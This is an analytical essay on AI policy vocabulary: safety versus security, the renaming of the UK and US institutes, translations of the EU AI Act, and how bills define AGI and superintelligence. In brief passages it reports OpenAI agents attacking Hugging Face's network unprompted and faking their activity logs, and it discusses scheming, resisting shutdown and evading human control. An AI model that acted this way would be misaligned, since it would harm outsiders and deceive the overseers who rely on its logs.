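Researchers distinguish AI safety from AI security in more than one way. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what needs protection, with safety work protecting the outside world from the system and security work protecting the system from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses intention instead, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks.

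The two tests usually agree. A self-driving car misreading a road sign in fog is a safety problem, but it becomes a security problem if the car misreads signs because someone tampered with its training data. The tests disagree when a criminal gets help with a nerve agent from an open-weight model. Nobody has attacked the model and the victims are outside it, which suggests safety, but the harm is deliberate, which suggests security. Governments usually call this security too, but they mean national security, the protection of a country.

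A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can be a security failure with hardly any effect on safety. Qi and colleagues discuss a jailbroken chatbot whose bomb-making instructions are too naive to be useful. The instructions put the public in little danger, but an outsider has still defeated the developer's protection.

The hardest case to classify is a model that attacks a network unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The attack was an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face but mainly a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own system had harmed an outsider without being told to. Lin and colleagues' definitions support calling it a safety failure, since they list misaligned objectives under safety and name only human adversaries (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders).

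The remedy may still have to come from security. Lin and colleagues use the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver can recalculate it to check whether noise has changed the message. An intelligent attacker can change the message and calculate a matching checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A developer whose activity logs can survive crashes and disk errors has protected them against accidents, as a checksum does. If its agents fake their own logs, as METR reported that OpenAI's agents did, the developer needs defences designed for an adversary.

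Risk estimates change in the same way. Qi and colleagues point out that even if a failure happens by accident only once in a million uses, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. With 10 million uses a day, it would happen by accident about ten times, which a developer might tolerate. A model that searches for ways around its restrictions behaves more like the attacker than like a careless user, so the accident rate would badly underestimate the danger.

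The choice of word can also affect who does the work. Qi and colleagues mention a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. They worry that when researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security, policymakers will read the term narrowly and leave security out. A statutory definition can prevent this. SB 53's definition of "critical safety incidents" includes some cases of unauthorised access to model weights, a security matter under either test, so the reporting duty isn't limited to safety in the narrow sense.

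### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK used "safety" as the broad term when it set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) included safety and security in the institute's scope and listed four priorities for testing: capabilities that malicious people could use, effects on society such as bias, the strength of systems' safeguards, and loss of control.

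Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

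Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change. His written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the security risks as priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things the institute would probably test. The team may have done little of this testing, but the government had announced it as a priority and now assigned it to other programmes.

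Loss of control remained part of the AI Security Institute's work. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. British officials therefore use "security" even when a model misbehaves without an attacker, which Lin and colleagues would call a safety problem.

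Critics were more concerned about the institute's new partners. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it takes as a sign that the government is turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It argues that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. The press release describes the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess frontier AI's risks. But an institute that depends on defence colleagues may find it awkward to tell them that a model they want is unsafe.

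*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute's security remit had evidently not been enough to guarantee its access, which it regained after 17 days.

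### The American centre and the international network

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

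CAISI's tasks include testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, checking foreign systems for backdoors and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. Its tests for national security risks should focus on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2025, an official who considered loss of control speculative could have excluded it as not "demonstrable", but that would be harder after the Hugging Face attack.

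A month after the announcement, Carvao described the renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Later events partly support MacKenzie. *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, a Mexican report published by Expansión in May 2026, describes government plans to evaluate new models before their release. But CAISI's director justified this work by its importance to national security, so the testing continued for a narrower stated purpose.

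The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of the renamed group's six task groups will work on bias and the limitations of generative tools. The names are a poor guide to what these bodies study, since the American consortium kept bias as a topic after its renaming, whereas the British institute dropped the topic when it adopted the word "security".

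The international network of institutes made a similar change. In November 2024 its founding members said they aimed to "advance AI safety", according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the need for evaluation to keep pace with the technology. Since then, the network's main product has been a guide for outside evaluators on choosing objectives, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

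The network's new name seems to have attracted little public criticism, although the trade publication MLex (2025) noted the change in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. One could object that the name describes a method but not its purpose, since an evaluator could measure a model to make it safer, to sell it or to choose it for military use.

None of these name changes altered what the law requires of developers. The UK institute isn't a regulator, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and the network issues guidance. The changes did affect which risks officials studied, and perhaps which findings governments wanted to hear.

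### The "apparent shift" in federal policy

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that Executive Order 14409 continued "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" under Biden's order to a focus on AI security. The Service gave encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) also describes a new security agenda, with more government involvement than the administration had favoured before.

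The shift is real but smaller than these examples suggest. Biden's order had both "Safe" and "Secure" in its title, and its definition of a dual-use foundation model already included cyberattacks, the only danger covered by the 2026 order's test. That test is meant to protect others from the model, whereas the Congressional Research Service's example of security is protecting the model itself.

Human control, which the 2026 test leaves out, reappeared three days after the order, when Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Alignment researchers want much the same from a model, but this requirement applies to what the government adopts, not to what companies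 release to the public.

### Languages with one word, or a different line

| Language | Protection from accidents | Protection from attackers | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safety | security | national security |
| Chinese | *anquan* | *anquan* | *guojia anquan* |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* | *nationale Sicherheit* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad* | *seguridad nacional* |
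| French | *sûreté* or *sécurité*, depending on the field | *sûreté* or *sécurité*, depending on the field | *sécurité nationale* |
| Japanese | *anzen*, or the loanword *sēfuti* | *sekyuriti* | *anzen hoshō* |
| Korean | *anjeon* | *boan* | *anbo* |

German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so the British renaming almost disappears in translation. A newspaper that called the body a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* in January 2025 could have used the same name in March. German engineers can use more exact terms when they need to, such as *Betriebssicherheit* for operational safety. The Spanish word *seguridad* has the same overlap. Expansión uses it for the former US AI Safety Institute and, a few paragraphs later, for national security.

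A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework's English title includes "Safety" and the committee's official English name includes "Cybersecurity", but both translate *anquan*. The framework covers stolen or altered models, data leaks and supply-chain attacks, as well as biased outputs and AI that people might one day fail to control. The translator's choice of word could therefore mislead American readers, who might expect only accidents and alignment from "safety" or only hackers from "security".

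Translators into English often avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report uses "safety and security risks" for risks in general, "safety evaluation" for tests of models and "supply chain security" for threats to components. The EU's code of practice also uses both words in the title of its chapter on systemic risk.

French also has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but neither consistently matches "safety" or "security". In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and *sécurité* is broader and also covers protection against malicious acts. In aviation, *sûreté* means protection against hijackers and bombs, while *sécurité* means preventing crashes. A French drafter writing about AI can follow either industry's usage.

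France named its own body the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA), officially the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security in English (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, 2025). LNE (2025), the French measurement laboratory and one of INESIA's four members, describes the institute's purpose as ensuring national security and building public trust. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* calls the foreign institutes *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*, using *sûreté* instead of *sécurité*.

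Canada's institute also has *sécurité* in its French name, but its English name is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so the same French word became "Security" in Paris and "Safety" in Ottawa. Yet the Government of Canada's English press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), quotes the responsible minister as welcoming the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". The French release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada (2024) uses one name throughout, so someone probably translated the minister's quotation from French without checking the official English title.

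The slip had no legal effect, and the institute's remit doesn't depend on the distinction between safety and security. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* includes impersonation and fraud among the risks the institute studies, along with systems that might hinder human oversight. The Canadian and UK institutes both study fraud, which Canada calls a safety risk and the UK calls a security risk.

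Japan avoided the choice by borrowing from English. The Japanese name of its AI Safety Institute spells the English words phonetically, so "safety" becomes *sēfuti*. The institute's 2024 guide for evaluators lists safety (*anzensei*) and security (*sekyuriti*) as two of six elements of "AI safety", so the loanword covers both.

Korean distinguishes the ideas more clearly than English does because it has separate words for national security (*anbo*) and protection against intruders (*boan*). Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a third word, *anjeon* (safety), in the name of the national institute. The Act defines AI safety broadly, as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from risks connected with AI, so the definition can cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A Korean minister who wanted to copy the British renaming would have to ask the legislature to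 amend the Act.

### One AI Act definition in four languages

Unlike an institute's name, the EU AI Act creates legal duties. The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and no version is the original for legal purposes. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is a good test of how translations distinguish the two words, because it lists possible harms to both "safety" and "public security".

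| English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" in Article 3(65), on systemic risk | *sûreté* | *Sicherheit* | *seguridad* |
| "public security" in Article 3(65) | *sécurité publique* | *öffentliche Sicherheit* | *seguridad pública* |
| "safety" in Article 1, on the Act's purpose | *sécurité* | *Sicherheit* | *seguridad* |
| "safety component" in Article 3(14) | *composant de sécurité* | *Sicherheitsbauteil* | *componente de seguridad* |

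The German and Spanish lists look repetitive because they name *Sicherheit* or *seguridad* and then *öffentliche Sicherheit* or *seguridad pública*. The French version avoids the repetition but translates "safety" as *sûreté* in its list and as *sécurité* in Article 1. A French developer might argue that *sûreté* means protection against hostile acts, as it does in aviation, and therefore excludes accidents caused by a model.

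The argument would almost certainly fail. The EU's Court of Justice compares the language versions, and if they differ, it interprets the provision by its purpose and the general scheme of the law, as it held in *Bouchereau* in 1977. Article 1 lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's purposes. The English, German and Spanish words all cover accidents, and nothing in the Act suggests that its drafters wanted to ignore them.

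Even if negotiators worked mostly in English, a court can't simply follow the English text or adopt the reading that most language versions support. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), a case about cigarettes bought abroad through an agent, the buyers' side asked the European Court of Justice to disregard the Danish and Greek versions, partly because Denmark and Greece together had only about 5% of the EU's population. The Court refused and gave every version the same weight.

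Differences between language versions can still change the result. In *Stauder* (1969), the German text of a decision on cheap butter for welfare recipients required coupons to carry the recipient's name, while other versions required only that officials could link each coupon to an individual. The Court adopted the less burdensome requirement because it was enough to prevent abuse. A developer facing a fine under the AI Act could cite the case if one language version imposed a stricter duty than the others, but it would have to show that the milder reading achieved the law's purpose.

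For Article 3(65), the choice of word has little effect on the duty because its list ends with "or". If a model helped criminals cut off a city's heating in winter, a German lawyer could classify the harm as a matter of *Sicherheit* or *öffentliche Sicherheit*, and the developer would have to assess the risk either way.

The term "safety component" comes closest to creating different duties under different language versions of the Act. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if a utility uses it as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. In English, a program that shuts a valve when pressure rises too high is clearly a safety component, and one that detects hackers probably isn't. The German term, *Sicherheitsbauteil*, could easily include both, and the maker of the hacker-detection program would then have many more obligations in Germany than in Ireland. Recital 55 prevents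 this by stating, in every language, that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled that a choice between "safety" and "security" in any language version of the Act changed a company's duties. Translation has mostly changed the emphasis. A single word might have widened a duty in only one place, and the drafters had already added a sentence to prevent that.

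## "Alignment", "AGI" and "superintelligence" in enacted law

Drafters of AI laws have mostly left out the terms "alignment", "AGI" and "superintelligence", though they can hardly avoid choosing between "safety" and "security". California's SB 53 uses none of the three terms in its definitions. The main exception is a section of an American defence act that orders the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence but doesn't define it.

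### Where the words appear

| Text | Kind of text | Word | What the word does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Operative | "Artificial general intelligence" | Names something a Pentagon committee must plan for |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Operative | "Alignment" | Names a training step that some developers must document |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | Recital | "Alignment with human intent" | Guides interpretation |
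| EU code of practice | Soft law | "Misalignment" | Names a propensity for developers to consider |
| Pentagon AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Executive document | "Imperfect alignment" | Names a risk to accept for the sake of speed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary accord | "Super Intelligence" | Appears in the title |
| S. 2938, introduced in 2025 | Bill | "Artificial superintelligence" | Names something a federal testing programme would study |
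| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bill | "Artificial superintelligence" | Names what the bill would ban |

None of the enacted texts makes a company's duties depend on whether its model is aligned, generally intelligent or superintelligent. The EU annex comes closest, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to describe in their technical documentation, where applicable, any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here "alignment" means a stage of training in which a developer adjusts a model so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The annex doesn't require the resulting model to be aligned.

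The table is based on a reading of individual texts, most of them US federal, rather than a search of every statute book, so another state or country may well have a law that uses one of the words. Even a complete word search would return irrelevant uses of "alignment", which lawmakers also apply to roads and to agreement between two sets of rules. It would also miss provisions that express the idea in other words, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's description of a system pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

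### AGI in the defence act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills legislators feel they must pass, which makes it a useful vehicle for AI proposals. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior officials by 1 April 2026.

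The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names artificial general intelligence in four of the committee's six responsibilities:

- writing a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- analysing technologies that could lead to AGI, from current frontier models to new kinds of chip
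- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI
- analysing how adversaries might use advanced AI, including AGI, and planning defences

Section 1535 defines only "artificial intelligence", using the definition in an earlier defence act, and "innovation ecosystem", meaning a regional network of companies, universities and government institutions. It does not define AGI, so the committee has to decide what AGI is before it can judge whether any system is approaching it.

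Definitions of AGI differ on how many tasks a system must perform as well as people. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use a definition from the technology company IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, describes AGI as potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks. A system that equalled people at nine out of ten cognitive tasks would be AGI under the second description but not the first.

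Congress Docket's description comes from its summary of S. 2604, a Senate bill for a very similar committee with the same chairs and deadlines. The bill called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and would have directed officials to write a strategy for adopting AGI, with possible funding through loans and purchase commitments. Section 1535 uses "Futures" instead of AGI in the committee's name, and its adoption strategy covers "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence".

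That second change has more practical effect than the new name. The strategy must include guardrails to keep people appropriately involved in decisions, and must assess how they could override a system. Basumallik and colleagues paraphrase the strategy's subject as "advanced AI and AGI", but the enacted term, "general purpose", normally describes models that already exist. Under that wording, the Pentagon has to plan for human control of those models even if AGI is never developed.

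Section 1535 places no duties on private developers. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The section expires on 31 December 2027. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had written to the Pentagon in March to ask for a briefing.

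An undefined term does little harm in a law of this kind, because an official who misjudges what AGI is will write a poor report, and no one will be imprisoned as a result. But it makes the report harder for Congress to assess. A committee that didn't want to change anything could adopt the "any task" definition and conclude that AGI was too remote to plan for.

### Executive documents and the White House accord

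In the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was probably using the researchers' term, although officials also use the word to mean agreement between offices. The memo directs the department's staff and does not regulate developers.

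Basumallik and colleagues contrast the memo with another section of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to write security standards for its AI contractors. In writing them, it must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing national security risks. The memo appears to have settled a similar question in favour of speed before officials had weighed the two sides.

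President Trump has made "superintelligence" harder to interpret. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning in the field, which is AI far beyond human ability.

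A week later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. No court can enforce it. Since companies can run such audits on their current models, "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title probably just means AI.

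A president can change the vocabulary of executive documents but can't amend a definition that Congress has enacted, so "artificial intelligence" in section 1535 keeps its meaning. The new usage could still confuse people, because a future order on buying "super intelligence" for federal offices might concern ordinary chatbots, while a bill in Congress would use nearly the same word for something its sponsors want to ban.

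### Reasons for leaving the words out

Legislators rarely explain why a word is missing from a law, but a drafter would have several reasons to avoid these three.

Nobody has agreed on a test for alignment, AGI or superintelligence. No instrument measures general intelligence in the way that a scale measures plutonium. A legislature can still choose a test, just as SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which doesn't correspond to any natural boundary. For example, a statute could define AGI as a system that outscores a group of licensed professionals on tasks chosen by a standards agency. Developers might then train their models for those tasks, or stop just short of the required score. The term "AGI" would also add little, since the tasks and the score would determine what the law covered.

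Vagueness is a greater obstacle for laws that carry prison sentences. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate how risky it was and decide how much risk was enough. A ban on systems "capable of" destroying humanity would also depend on an estimate of risk. But the Court said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor could argue that a ban on superintelligence is similar to those laws because it applies to a particular system, which experts can examine. Vagueness is also much less of a constitutional problem for a law that only requires a company to file a report.

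A law about superintelligence depends on forecasts too. The software writer Ganglani (2026) argues in a blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that no model on the market meets the definition in the bill of that name, so enforcing the bill becomes "a forecasting problem". But Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" before anyone had cloned a person. Parliament could do this because it knew which act to forbid. AI researchers can't identify a comparable step that turns an ordinary model into a superintelligent one, and a developer might learn that it had taken that step only by testing the result.

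The words are also associated with effective altruists, who have done much to spread concern about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made that term widely known. A legislator who wanted votes from people suspicious of this movement had reason to write about deaths and property damage instead. This reason had weakened by late 2026, because a socialist senator wanted to ban superintelligence and a Republican president wanted to "encourage" it, although they were partly talking about different things.

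The most serious objection to leaving these terms out of statutes is that the law may then fail to address the risk they describe. Suppose a company trains a system that outperforms every human specialist, appears to follow instructions and has harmed nobody. SB 53 would require a large developer to assess the system's catastrophic risks and publish a report, as for any other model above the compute threshold. The system's general ability would not trigger any further duty, and the company would not need anyone's permission to build a more capable one. People who fear superintelligence expect oversight to fail at about this point, because human reviewers can no longer check the system's work.

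A legislature could regulate the specific abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. This gives developers clearer notice, but it only works if drafters can list the important abilities in advance. A word like "superintelligence" is attractive because it covers abilities nobody has thought of, but that also makes it hard to apply. A legislature can also use such terms without regulating the risk. Section 1535 mentions AGI four times but does not change the duties of developers of the most capable models.

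### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban.

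Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which Ganglani says means closure by court order.

With penalties like these, the exact wording of the definition matters, but the sponsors have described it in three different ways. Two of the descriptions date from 3 September. One is in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the other is in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The third is in their release on introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

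| Description | Ability compared with people | Or power to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" |
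| Press release, 23 September | "Exceeds" people "across most domains" | Can "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

Journalists and lawyers have added further versions of the definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report based on an early copy of the bill, keeps the words "plan and execute" and applies them to humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) instead defines superintelligence by a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research and continuing to run despite a person's attempts to shut the system down. The law firm may have confused the definition with the bill's separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A court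 would apply the bill's text rather than a summary, but the summaries show how much small changes in wording would matter.

All three of the sponsors' versions clearly exclude a chess program. It beats every human player, but only at chess, so it doesn't exceed people across "most domains" or even "a broad range" of them, and it can't overthrow a government.

A small model that designs viruses is harder to classify. It might be unable to write a sentence, so it fails the comparison with people. But if one of its designs could kill nearly everyone, it might have "sufficient capabilities to destroy" humanity and could then count as a superintelligence under the September 23 wording. Ganglani makes the same point about a narrow model that can design a pathogen. The words "plan and execute" would probably exclude such a model, because it only proposes genetic sequences, and a person has to plan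 the attack, do the laboratory work and release the virus.

Whether the strongest general models of late 2026 qualify as superintelligences depends on how officials count fields of intellectual work. Suppose officials define 100 fields and find that a model matches people in 15 and beats them in 30. Those 45 fields could reasonably count as "a broad range", so the model would be a superintelligence under the first summary. It would not be one under the later wording, which requires it to beat people in more than 50. These counts would change if officials treated mathematics as ten fields instead of one.

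The summaries don't specify which people to compare the model with, either. The best current models might already be better than an average adult at answering written questions in most fields. They would do much worse against leading specialists who had months to work on a problem. Ganglani's claim that no model comes close depends on the second comparison, or one nearly as demanding.

Nobody can test directly whether a system can disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to test smaller skills, such as breaking into networks or persuading people, and estimate what a system could do with them together. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can plan and carry out a break-in, but that is very far from what the bill describes. The first summary used the word "undermining", which the September 23 release doesn't include. That word would have made the legal test easier to meet, since a model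 that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without controlling anything.

The requirement of recklessness would give researchers some protection. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so someone who never suspected that a model was superintelligent should escape conviction. The requirement could also discourage caution, because staff memos about the danger would be evidence against a company, and a company that never considered the question would have no such memos.

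### Precursors and the pause

The bill's separate ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, to which Casar drew attention, might affect companies before the ban on superintelligence does. Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Existing models have shown some of them, as when OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs.

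Precursors are easier to prove than superintelligence but cover much more. A poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs, so unless the bill restricts the precursors to advanced systems, they could cover a poker program even though the main definition excludes a chess program. Ganglani raises a similar problem with self-improvement. Developers already use software to search automatically for better training settings, which he calls a weak form of self-improvement.

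The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until the new department had its staff and rules in place. The Standard reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a compute threshold the department's head would adjust every year. During the pause, companies couldn't train or fine-tune such systems or release new ones.

Supporters accept that the central term is uncertain and see that as a reason to act. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

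Forbidding companies to *pursue* superintelligence could strengthen the bill. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that companies openly say their mission is to create it. A prosecutor could prove a declared aim from speeches and investor documents without measuring a model's intelligence. But companies could avoid such a law by dropping the word from their speeches and continuing the same research.

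### Other bills and the next defence act

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was already before Congress and defined superintelligence in more detail. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers who release a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that get around human control.

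Neither a chess program nor the small virus-designing model meets that definition. The definition also matters less than the one in the Sanders bill, because the compute threshold determines which developers have duties. "Superintelligence" only describes what the programme would look for. According to the text reproduced on Congress.wiki, officials would assess whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

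According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 also lists "scheming behavior" as an adverse incident, alongside loss of control. SB 53's drafters avoided the word "scheming". Officials applying S. 2938's term would have to judge a system's aims as well as its conduct.

A March 2026 draft bill to stop the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes in its findings a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The moratorium itself depends on a definition of buildings and equipment, so enforcing it would not require deciding what counts as superintelligence.

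Some newer proposals focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones with little human involvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring, and Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require companies to report unsafe cases of it. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add related disclosure and audit requirements. Because recursive self-improvement is a process, an auditor could look for it in a company's records, much as Britain's cloning law let investigators look for a particular procedure. But it comes in degrees. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, so a statute would have to specify how much human involvement is too little.

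The defence act for fiscal 2027 could address the gap in section 1535. An amendment dated 16 June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon review industry, scientific and classified documents that describe AGI, then "develop and maintain an internal set of definitions". Internal definitions would suit a department planning for its own use of AI, and staff could revise them without going back to Congress, but they would not help a developer that never saw them. In early December, members of Congress were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the act, and there was no public sign that the final text would define AGI.

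Neither version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had left committee by then. Both will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants a ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1". But the Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.
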